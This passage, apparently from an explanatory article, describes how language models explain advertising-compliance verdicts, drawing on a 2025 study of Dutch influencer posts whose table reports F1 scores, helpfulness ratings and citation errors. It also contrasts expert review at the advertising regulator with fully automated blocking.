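The model's explanation for an ad promoting a student event with the slogan "Get Pounded on Smirnoff" was weaker. It gave one convincing reason, that the slogan encouraged heavy drinking. It also gave the reason that an ad aimed at students might appeal to people under 18, even though it noted that the event admitted only adults. An advertiser could easily dispute the second reason and use it to cast doubt on the first.

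Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations systematically in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*. They gave small, inexpensive models 1,143 Instagram posts by influencers registered in the Netherlands and asked whether each post was advertising. The posts included 592 openly labeled ads, 127 hidden ads and 424 ordinary posts. The researchers removed the labels from the labeled ads. Some prompts only named the Dutch advertising codes, others included the full text of the codes, and others included both the text and explanatory notes.

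The models reached F1 scores of up to 0.93 on the basic task, although a simple word-based classifier reached 0.88. The models' scores fell by more than ten points on 95 posts that had divided the human experts or left them unsure. Adding the legal text did not consistently improve detection, but it made the explanations much better.

| Model and prompt | F1 | Helpfulness, out of 5 | No legal citation | Unclear citation | Invented citation |
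|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, names only | 0.92 | 3.31 | 81% | 26% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, text and notes | 0.92 | 4.37 | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano, names only | 0.92 | 3.29 | 79% | 36% | 7% |
| GPT-5 nano, text and notes | 0.90 | 4.13 | 1% | 31% | 1% |

Two research assistants with legal training rated the explanations for helpfulness and marked the errors. Their agreement on the posts they both labeled was modest (an alpha of 0.37), so small differences between the models mean little. A senior legal scholar who read four explanations was less impressed and compared them to the work of "a rather poorly performing first-year law student". The explanations cited irrelevant rules and didn't work through the conditions that define advertising. Stronger models may well do better.

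If a model's detection scores are just as high without the text of the rules, it may be recognizing promotional language and adding the legal reasons afterwards. Gui and colleagues suggest that the models rely on such language. An explanation can then cite the right rule even though that rule had little to do with the verdict, and the model might still flag the ad after the advertiser showed that the rule didn't apply.

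The ASA avoids part of this problem by having experts make the decision. An expert can discard the model's weaker reasons, check the rule and give the advertiser an explanation that a person is prepared to defend. The model only has to pick out ads that are worth a few minutes of an expert's time.

A platform that blocks ads automatically has no such protection. It would struggle to justify telling the watch-case seller that "high-quality materials" is deceptive, but it could more easily justify asking for evidence.
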